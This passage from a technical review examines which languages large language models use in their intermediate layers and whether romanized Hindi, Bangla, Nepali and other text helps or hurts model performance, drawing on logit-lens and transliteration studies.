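*What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* covers 54 translation tasks in 13 languages. When Aya-23 8B translated from English into Chinese, several languages, including Japanese, were active between layers 20 and 27, though English was the strongest. In Llama-3.1 8B, English dominated and few other languages appeared.

The Japanese readings suggest that Aya's middle layers do not simply favour Latin letters. But Chinese and Japanese share many characters, and the word list reduces this overlap without removing it. In the sample prompt, the Chinese word for "heart", 心脏, begins with the same character as the Japanese 心臓, so a method that counts the first token of a word could assign that character to both languages.

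On the same task, Chinese appeared in most layers of Chinese-LLaMA-2 7B, a version of Llama-2 further trained on Chinese. Chinese was also the target language, so the model may have reached its answer early. A target language other than Chinese or English would better show whether Chinese had become an intermediate language.

#### Japanese as the intermediate language

Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) ran that kind of test with Japanese in *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*. They compared three 13-billion-parameter models: Llama-2, Swallow (Llama-2 with further training, mostly on Japanese) and LLM-jp (trained from scratch on equal amounts of English and Japanese). The table shows which languages appeared in the intermediate layers. The last two columns come from the cloze task.

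| Model | Writing Japanese | Writing Chinese | Writing French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | English | English | English |
| Swallow | English and Japanese | English and Japanese, with English higher | English and Japanese, with English higher |
| LLM-jp | Mostly Japanese | Japanese higher than English | English higher than Japanese |

LLM-jp's results for Chinese are the most relevant. If models always defaulted to Latin script, Latin letters would appear in the intermediate representations before the Chinese word, and if they always relied on English, English words would appear there. LLM-jp's intermediate representations favoured Japanese instead, although half of its training text was English.

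Zhong and colleagues conclude that a model with two main training languages uses the one more closely related to the target as its intermediate language. Their results could also be explained if LLM-jp uses the one that shares the target's script. Japanese and Chinese belong to different language families but share characters, English and French share an alphabet, and both pairs share much vocabulary. Vietnamese would be a useful target because it has many words of Chinese origin, as Japanese does, but uses Latin letters. If LLM-jp used English as its intermediate language for Vietnamese, that would support the script explanation.

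Swallow is one exception to the pattern. In translation between French and Chinese, it showed more Japanese when the target was French than when the target was Chinese. The researchers suggest that French–Chinese word pairs in its training text might have caused this, but they could not check.

They also examined whether the intermediate language affects the content of an answer. Asked in Japanese when the school year starts in Japan, Llama-2 favoured September in its middle layers and reached the correct answer, April, only near the output. LLM-jp did not show this pattern. A preference for Latin letters cannot explain a wrong month, so the example suggests the bias in Llama-2 goes beyond spelling. But schools in China and much of Europe also start in September, so the error need not come from English.

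#### Telling Japanese from Chinese

To tell Japanese from Chinese, Zhong and colleagues chose word pairs written with different characters in the two languages, and multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens in a word so that one shared character could not decide the result. Their example for "principle" is 原則 in Japanese and 原则 in Chinese, where only the second character differs. But the Japanese form is also the traditional Chinese spelling, still standard in Taiwan and Hong Kong, so in Llama-2 or Swallow a reading of 原則 labeled Japanese could be traditional Chinese. This is less likely in LLM-jp, whose listed training data contains only English and Japanese.

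Jinnai encountered the same problem in *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (July 2026), the study of the Japanese-reasoning model CAT-Thinking. CAT-Thinking's base model, a newer Swallow built on Qwen-3, usually reasons in English when the question is in English. Jinnai applied the logit lens to the first token of each model's reasoning. The readings were similar in most layers and differed only in the last few, where CAT-Thinking's shifted to non-English tokens and Swallow's to English ones.

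This late separation suggests that the training mainly changed the final choice of language. But because the count does not distinguish Japanese from Chinese, the non-English readings in earlier layers could be Japanese, Chinese or a mixture.

Japanese also uses two scripts that Chinese does not. One of them, hiragana, spells grammatical endings and particles, and Jinnai used it to confirm that the finished reasoning was in Japanese. The same check on the decoded tokens would give a minimum estimate of how much Japanese the hidden layers contain, because it would miss Japanese words written only in characters shared with Chinese but would not mistake Chinese for Japanese.

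### Which claims about English survive?

The script objection defeats some claims about English and leaves others intact.

| Claim | Does it survive? | More accurate wording |
|---|---|---|
| English words appear in Llama-2 before French and German ones | Yes | The English word is usually easier to decode in the middle layers than the target word |
| Models choose nouns and verbs in English | In part | In several models trained mostly on English, English equivalents often appear before nouns and verbs in other languages |
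| Models translate into English and then out of it | Not established | The middle layers may hold concepts that lie nearest to English tokens |
| Latin letters in the hidden layers are a sign of English | No | They are a sign of English only when they spell English words |
| Multilingual models default to English | Too broad | Models tend to favour a language that dominated their training, and the target can affect which one |

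The fourth row matters most for latent romanization. A reading such as *aza* or *adu* is evidence about spelling and should not be counted as evidence of English. Studies that group tokens only by script cannot separate these two kinds of evidence, but the French and German results and the English function words in the Norwegian test can be used to do so.

Latin script is also not every model's default, since LLM-jp uses Japanese as an intermediate before writing Chinese. Models trained mostly on English may have a preference for Latin letters as well as one for English, but the German comparison in Gemma is too little evidence to measure the preference for Latin letters separately.

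Because Serbian is written in both Cyrillic and Latin script, one experiment could measure a model's preference for English and its preference for Latin script. An experimenter could ask the model to translate the French *livre* into Serbian, once as књига and once as *knjiga*. If the model anchors on English, "book" should appear in the middle layers in both cases. If it defaults to Latin script, *knjiga* should also appear before књига when the target is Cyrillic, but no Cyrillic form should appear before *knjiga* when the target is Latin. If both predictions held, the layers at which "book" and *knjiga* appeared would show where the preference for English ends and the preference for Latin script begins.

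## Do models perform better when text is romanized?

If a model internally relies on Latin spellings when it writes Hindi or Tamil, it might do better with text that is already in Latin letters. Saji and colleagues suggest that this reliance could explain why training on romanized text helped in earlier studies. Experiments since 2024 have found gains in some settings and losses in others. Most of the gains have simpler explanations, and newer models usually do worse on romanized text.

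### RomanSetu

The search for latent romanization grew out of one of these gains. In *RomanSetu*, Husain, Dabre and colleagues (2024) adapted Llama-2 7B to Hindi, Marathi, Gujarati, Tamil and Malayalam. Several of them later worked on *RomanLens*.

The researchers continued pretraining two versions of Llama-2 on about 500 million words of web text per language, plus English. The Indian-language text was in native script for one version and romanized with the program IndicXlit for the other. The researchers then trained each version to follow instructions, using 120,000 examples per language in that version's script. Both versions kept Llama-2's original vocabulary, with no added tokens.

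The table shows how many tokens each script needs per word and how well the two versions translated from English. The scores are chrF, a version of chrF++ that compares only letters.

| Language | Tokens per word, native | Tokens per word, romanized | Score, native version | Score, romanized version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarati | 18.4 | 3.4 | 23.9 | 26.0 |
| Hindi | 7.4 | 3.0 | 44.1 | 49.1 |
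| Malayalam | 12.9 | 5.0 | 39.4 | 42.8 |
| Marathi | 8.9 | 3.6 | 40.3 | 44.8 |
| Tamil | 12.1 | 4.9 | 39.3 | 41.5 |

For these scores, Husain and colleagues converted the romanized translations back to native script, which introduced some errors. When they compared both versions in Latin letters instead, the average gain rose from 3.4 to 6.7 points. Their summary table probably contains a mistake. It implies a gain of 9.5 points, but its figure for the romanized version matches the native version's average in Latin letters.

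Romanization also improved the summarization score from 7.8 to 12.6, but it made little difference when the models translated into English (49.8 against 50.8). The romanized version did better on a test of causal reasoning (45.5 against 37.3) but worse on sentiment (82.4 against 88.9) and yes/no questions (47.0 against 60.0).

Testing Llama-2 before this extra training is a more direct way to study any romanized intermediate forms it already has. This is the model in which Saji and colleagues saw pieces of *darwaza* ("door"). Yet with one worked example in the prompt, it translated into English equally well from native and romanized text (22.5 for both). These translation scores are so low that they could hide a real difference, and the model did better on romanized text in reading comprehension (19.7 against 9.8).

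### Romanized text in prompts

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Role of Transliteration in In-Context Learning for Low-resource Languages*, tested Llama-2 7B, Mistral-7B and four sizes of the multilingual model BLOOM without training them further. Each prompt contained a few solved examples followed by a new text in a language with a non-Latin script. The researchers supplied the text in its original script, in Latin letters, or in both. They romanized it with Uroman, a program that covers almost every script.

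On one task, finding the names of people, places and organizations, Latin letters alone improved the scores of all six models by 0.8 to 4.9 points. Ma and colleagues attribute the gains to names that many languages share. A model that has learned "Canada" from English can recognize a romanized version of the name even if it handles the original script poorly.

All six models were worse at identifying the topic of a sentence when given only Latin letters. Llama-2's score fell from 37.2 to 21.6, and the largest BLOOM model's fell from 53.5 to 24.3. Supplying both scripts raised Llama-2's score to 48.5, but the other five models' scores changed by between −9.0 and +1.4 points. If Latin letters were generally easier for these models to use, the benefit should not be mostly limited to names.

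### Letters, sounds and shared tokens

Romanization gives languages the same letters, makes related words look alike, and changes how the tokenizer divides words, all at the same time. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Happiness is Sharing a Vocabulary*, separated some of these effects by training 16 small models from scratch. These were encoders, which process a whole text at once, usually to classify or label it, unlike Llama and Gemma, which are decoder-only models that write text one token at a time.

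The researchers used four sets of eight languages and prepared each set in four ways: in its usual scripts, in the phonetic alphabet IPA, in romanized form, and as a cipher. To make the cipher, they shifted every letter of the romanized text by a fixed number of places in the alphabet, with a different shift for each language. A shift of four turns "apple" into *ettpi*. The languages still share an alphabet, but similar-sounding words in different languages are no longer spelled alike.

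The table shows how the models trained on similar languages in different scripts performed on languages absent from their pretraining. A score of 1 is perfect.

| Form of the text | Finding names | Parts of speech | Logical inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual script | 0.632 | 0.767 | 0.594 |
| Cipher | 0.677 | 0.877 | 0.614 |
| IPA | 0.679 | 0.876 | 0.616 |
| Romanized | 0.715 | 0.884 | 0.623 |

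Romanization scored highest here and in 11 of the 12 comparisons across all language sets. But the cipher, which has no meaningful link to pronunciation across languages, achieved 54% to 93% of romanization's gain. Jung and colleagues explain that the cipher removes unknown tokens, which stand for characters the tokenizer has never seen. Llama-2 and similar models can represent such characters as bytes, so this part of the gain may not apply to them.

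The rest of the gain seems to come from longer tokens that several languages share. Performance correlated only weakly with tokens per word (−0.16) but more strongly with the share of the vocabulary that a language used (0.42), and romanized text used more of the vocabulary. Sound still matters in this account because similar pronunciation gives different languages the same longer tokens.

Romanization made little difference for languages that were part of pretraining. In the same set of models, the score for finding names in these languages was 0.841 in their usual scripts and 0.845 in Latin letters.

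### Models trained only on romanized text

RomanSetu started from a model already trained on English, which gave Latin letters an advantage. *One Script Instead of Hundreds?* (Ebing, Keller and Glavaš, 2026) removed that advantage by training encoders from scratch, with a separate model and tokenizer for each combination of language and script. Within each language, all models trained on the same documents with the same amount of compute.

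The study compared two romanization programs. Uroman uses only plain Latin letters, while UConv follows published standards and keeps accents and other marks. The table shows average scores over five tasks.

| Language | Native script | Uroman | UConv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 80.3 | 80.7 | 80.3 |
| Hindi | 81.0 | 80.7 | 80.9 |
| Russian | 81.8 | 81.6 | 82.0 |
| Chinese | 78.4 | 74.1 | 76.3 |

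Arabic, Hindi and Russian, whose letters represent sounds, lost almost nothing. Vietnamese, which already uses Latin script, also did about as well after Uroman removed its tone marks. Japanese followed the Chinese pattern, losing 3.2 points under Uroman and 1.3 under UConv.

In Chinese and Japanese, romanization merges words that sound alike, though the extra marks that UConv keeps restore some of the distinctions. Performance fell more when models labeled individual words or characters than when they classified whole texts, where context can show which word the writer meant.

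Ebing and colleagues also trained one model on all six languages together. The romanized version averaged 75.8 and the native-script version 76.9, a difference within the variation between training runs. Sharing more tokens did not help these languages or clearly harm them.

These results suggest that Latin letters have no general advantage when both scripts get equal training and a suitable tokenizer. The contrast between Chinese and the alphabetic languages resembles the pattern in latent romanization, but it cannot come from the same mechanism, because the romanized models were not trained on native script and so could not have used Latin letters as an intermediate step toward it.

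### Later tests on decoder-only models

Jayakumar and colleagues found few studies of transliteration in decoder-only models. Besides RomanSetu and the work on prompts, their survey covers a 2025 method by Zhuang, Sun and Zhao that converts text to another script and back without loss. In translation of languages with little training data, the method outperformed the usual approach of adding new tokens. It builds on Huffman coding, which normally assigns codes by frequency. If its codes ignore pronunciation, the gain cannot come from an internal form that spells out sounds.

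In newer comparisons, models mostly perform better on native script. Jawad, Jim and colleagues (2026), in *5-Dialects-BN*, asked seven models to translate Bangla, including five regional dialects, into English from both scripts. Without examples in the prompt, Llama-3.1 8B had a BLEU score of 42.5 on native text and 26.9 on romanized text. BLEU measures how many short word sequences match a reference translation. Five other models scored 6 to 13 points lower on romanized text, and the seventh produced almost no usable output in either script.

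Performance fell even though romanized Bangla generally took fewer tokens than native Bangla. Llama-3.1 8B had the largest drop, although Gurgurov and colleagues found romanized tokens in its hidden layers. A model can therefore show latent romanization and still perform much worse on romanized text.

Jawad and colleagues state that romanized text did worse under every method they tried, but their table contradicts this. When the prompt told the models to reason in steps, one of which dealt with transliteration, five of the seven scored higher on romanized text, some only slightly. They also report a gap of exactly 12.0 points for all four models they fine-tuned, which is implausibly uniform. The results from prompts without examples are safer to rely on.

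Khullar and colleagues found a smaller performance drop on health messages. To hold the content constant, they had GPT-4o translate 453 prompts from the medical benchmark HealthBench into six languages, in both native and Roman scripts. Five models then judged how urgent each message was, and on average they scored 5.4 points lower on the romanized versions.

The two studies disagree about what causes the loss. Jawad and colleagues conclude that romanization destroys information irreversibly, because converting romanized Bangla back to native script with fixed rules recovered almost none of the lost performance. But when Khullar and colleagues used GPT-4o to convert real romanized messages back, Qwen3-80B's score rose from 70.5 to 78.0, close to its 78.2 on messages that users had written in native script. A language model can often use context to work out which of several words a spelling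 represents, but fixed rules cannot. The failure of fixed rules on Bangla therefore does not show that the information was gone.

### Why a gain would not prove a bridge

Shorter text can improve performance even if the model uses no intermediate form. Suppose a model chooses each token correctly 99% of the time, and one wrong token spoils a word. It would write 83% of Gujarati words correctly at 18.4 tokens per word, and 97% at 3.4.

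Token counts don't fully explain RomanSetu's results, though. Romanization saved the most tokens in Gujarati but improved performance there the least, while Hindi improved the most with a much smaller saving. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (Pant, Newpane and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned three models, of which Gemma-2 2B needed the fewest tokens per word and scored worst on every measure. It was also the smallest, so the comparison does not isolate the tokenizer's effect.

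Shared vocabulary is another possible cause. Romanization can turn the Hindi spelling of the English loanword "ball" back into a familiar English token, and it does the same for many names. A model could use what it learned about those tokens without producing a Latin spelling before it writes Devanagari.

Extra training can account for most of an apparent gain from romanization. In RomanSetu, the romanized version's score for translation from English rose from 14.2 in the original Llama-2 to 40.8, but the native version's score also rose, from 14.0 to 37.4. Without the native version for comparison, the whole improvement would have looked like an effect of romanization.

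A stricter control would repeat the romanized training with each Latin token consistently replaced by a different one. The text would stay the same length, but its tokens would no longer match English words or Hindi sounds. Any advantage of ordinary romanization over this version would come from what the model had already learned about Latin spellings. But that learning might help the model process romanized Hindi without being used when it generates Devanagari.

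### Why a loss would not refute one

Latent romanization appears while a model writes native script, but most of these experiments test how well it reads romanized text. Romanized input provides only letters, from which the model has to recover the meaning, whereas a hidden state can hold a spelling together with its meaning.

That is hard when spellings are ambiguous. In the romanized Nepali that Pant and colleagues used, *pani* can mean "also" or "water", which are spelled differently in Devanagari. In a sample of Nepali text, 13.8% of all words had merged spellings of this kind.

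A model may also have seen little romanized text, or software may have romanized the input with spellings the model has seldom seen. Jawad and colleagues found that the size of the loss depended on the romanization scheme. One model lost 4.6 points with their main scheme and 8.9 with another.

Some of the loss may also arise after the model has understood the text. Khullar and colleagues selected health messages that the model had understood in both romanized and native script, as judged by a second model from the first model's written reasoning. The first model still scored 70.9 on the romanized versions and 74.8 on the native ones.

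Poor romanized writing is also hard to interpret. When Sharma and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-35B for romanized Kannada, about 16% of its responses were almost entirely in English. The model might lack romanized Kannada altogether, or it might have partial Latin spellings in its hidden layers but fail to write them out. The researchers did not ask for the same responses in Kannada script, so their results cannot show whether the problem was the script or the language.

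A more informative experiment would measure latent romanization and performance in the same model, on the same words. If the two are connected, romanized prompts should help more with words that show strong romanized signals when the model writes in the native script than with other words of similar frequency and token length. Even if they did, researchers would still need to intervene on the hidden states to show that the model uses the signal.
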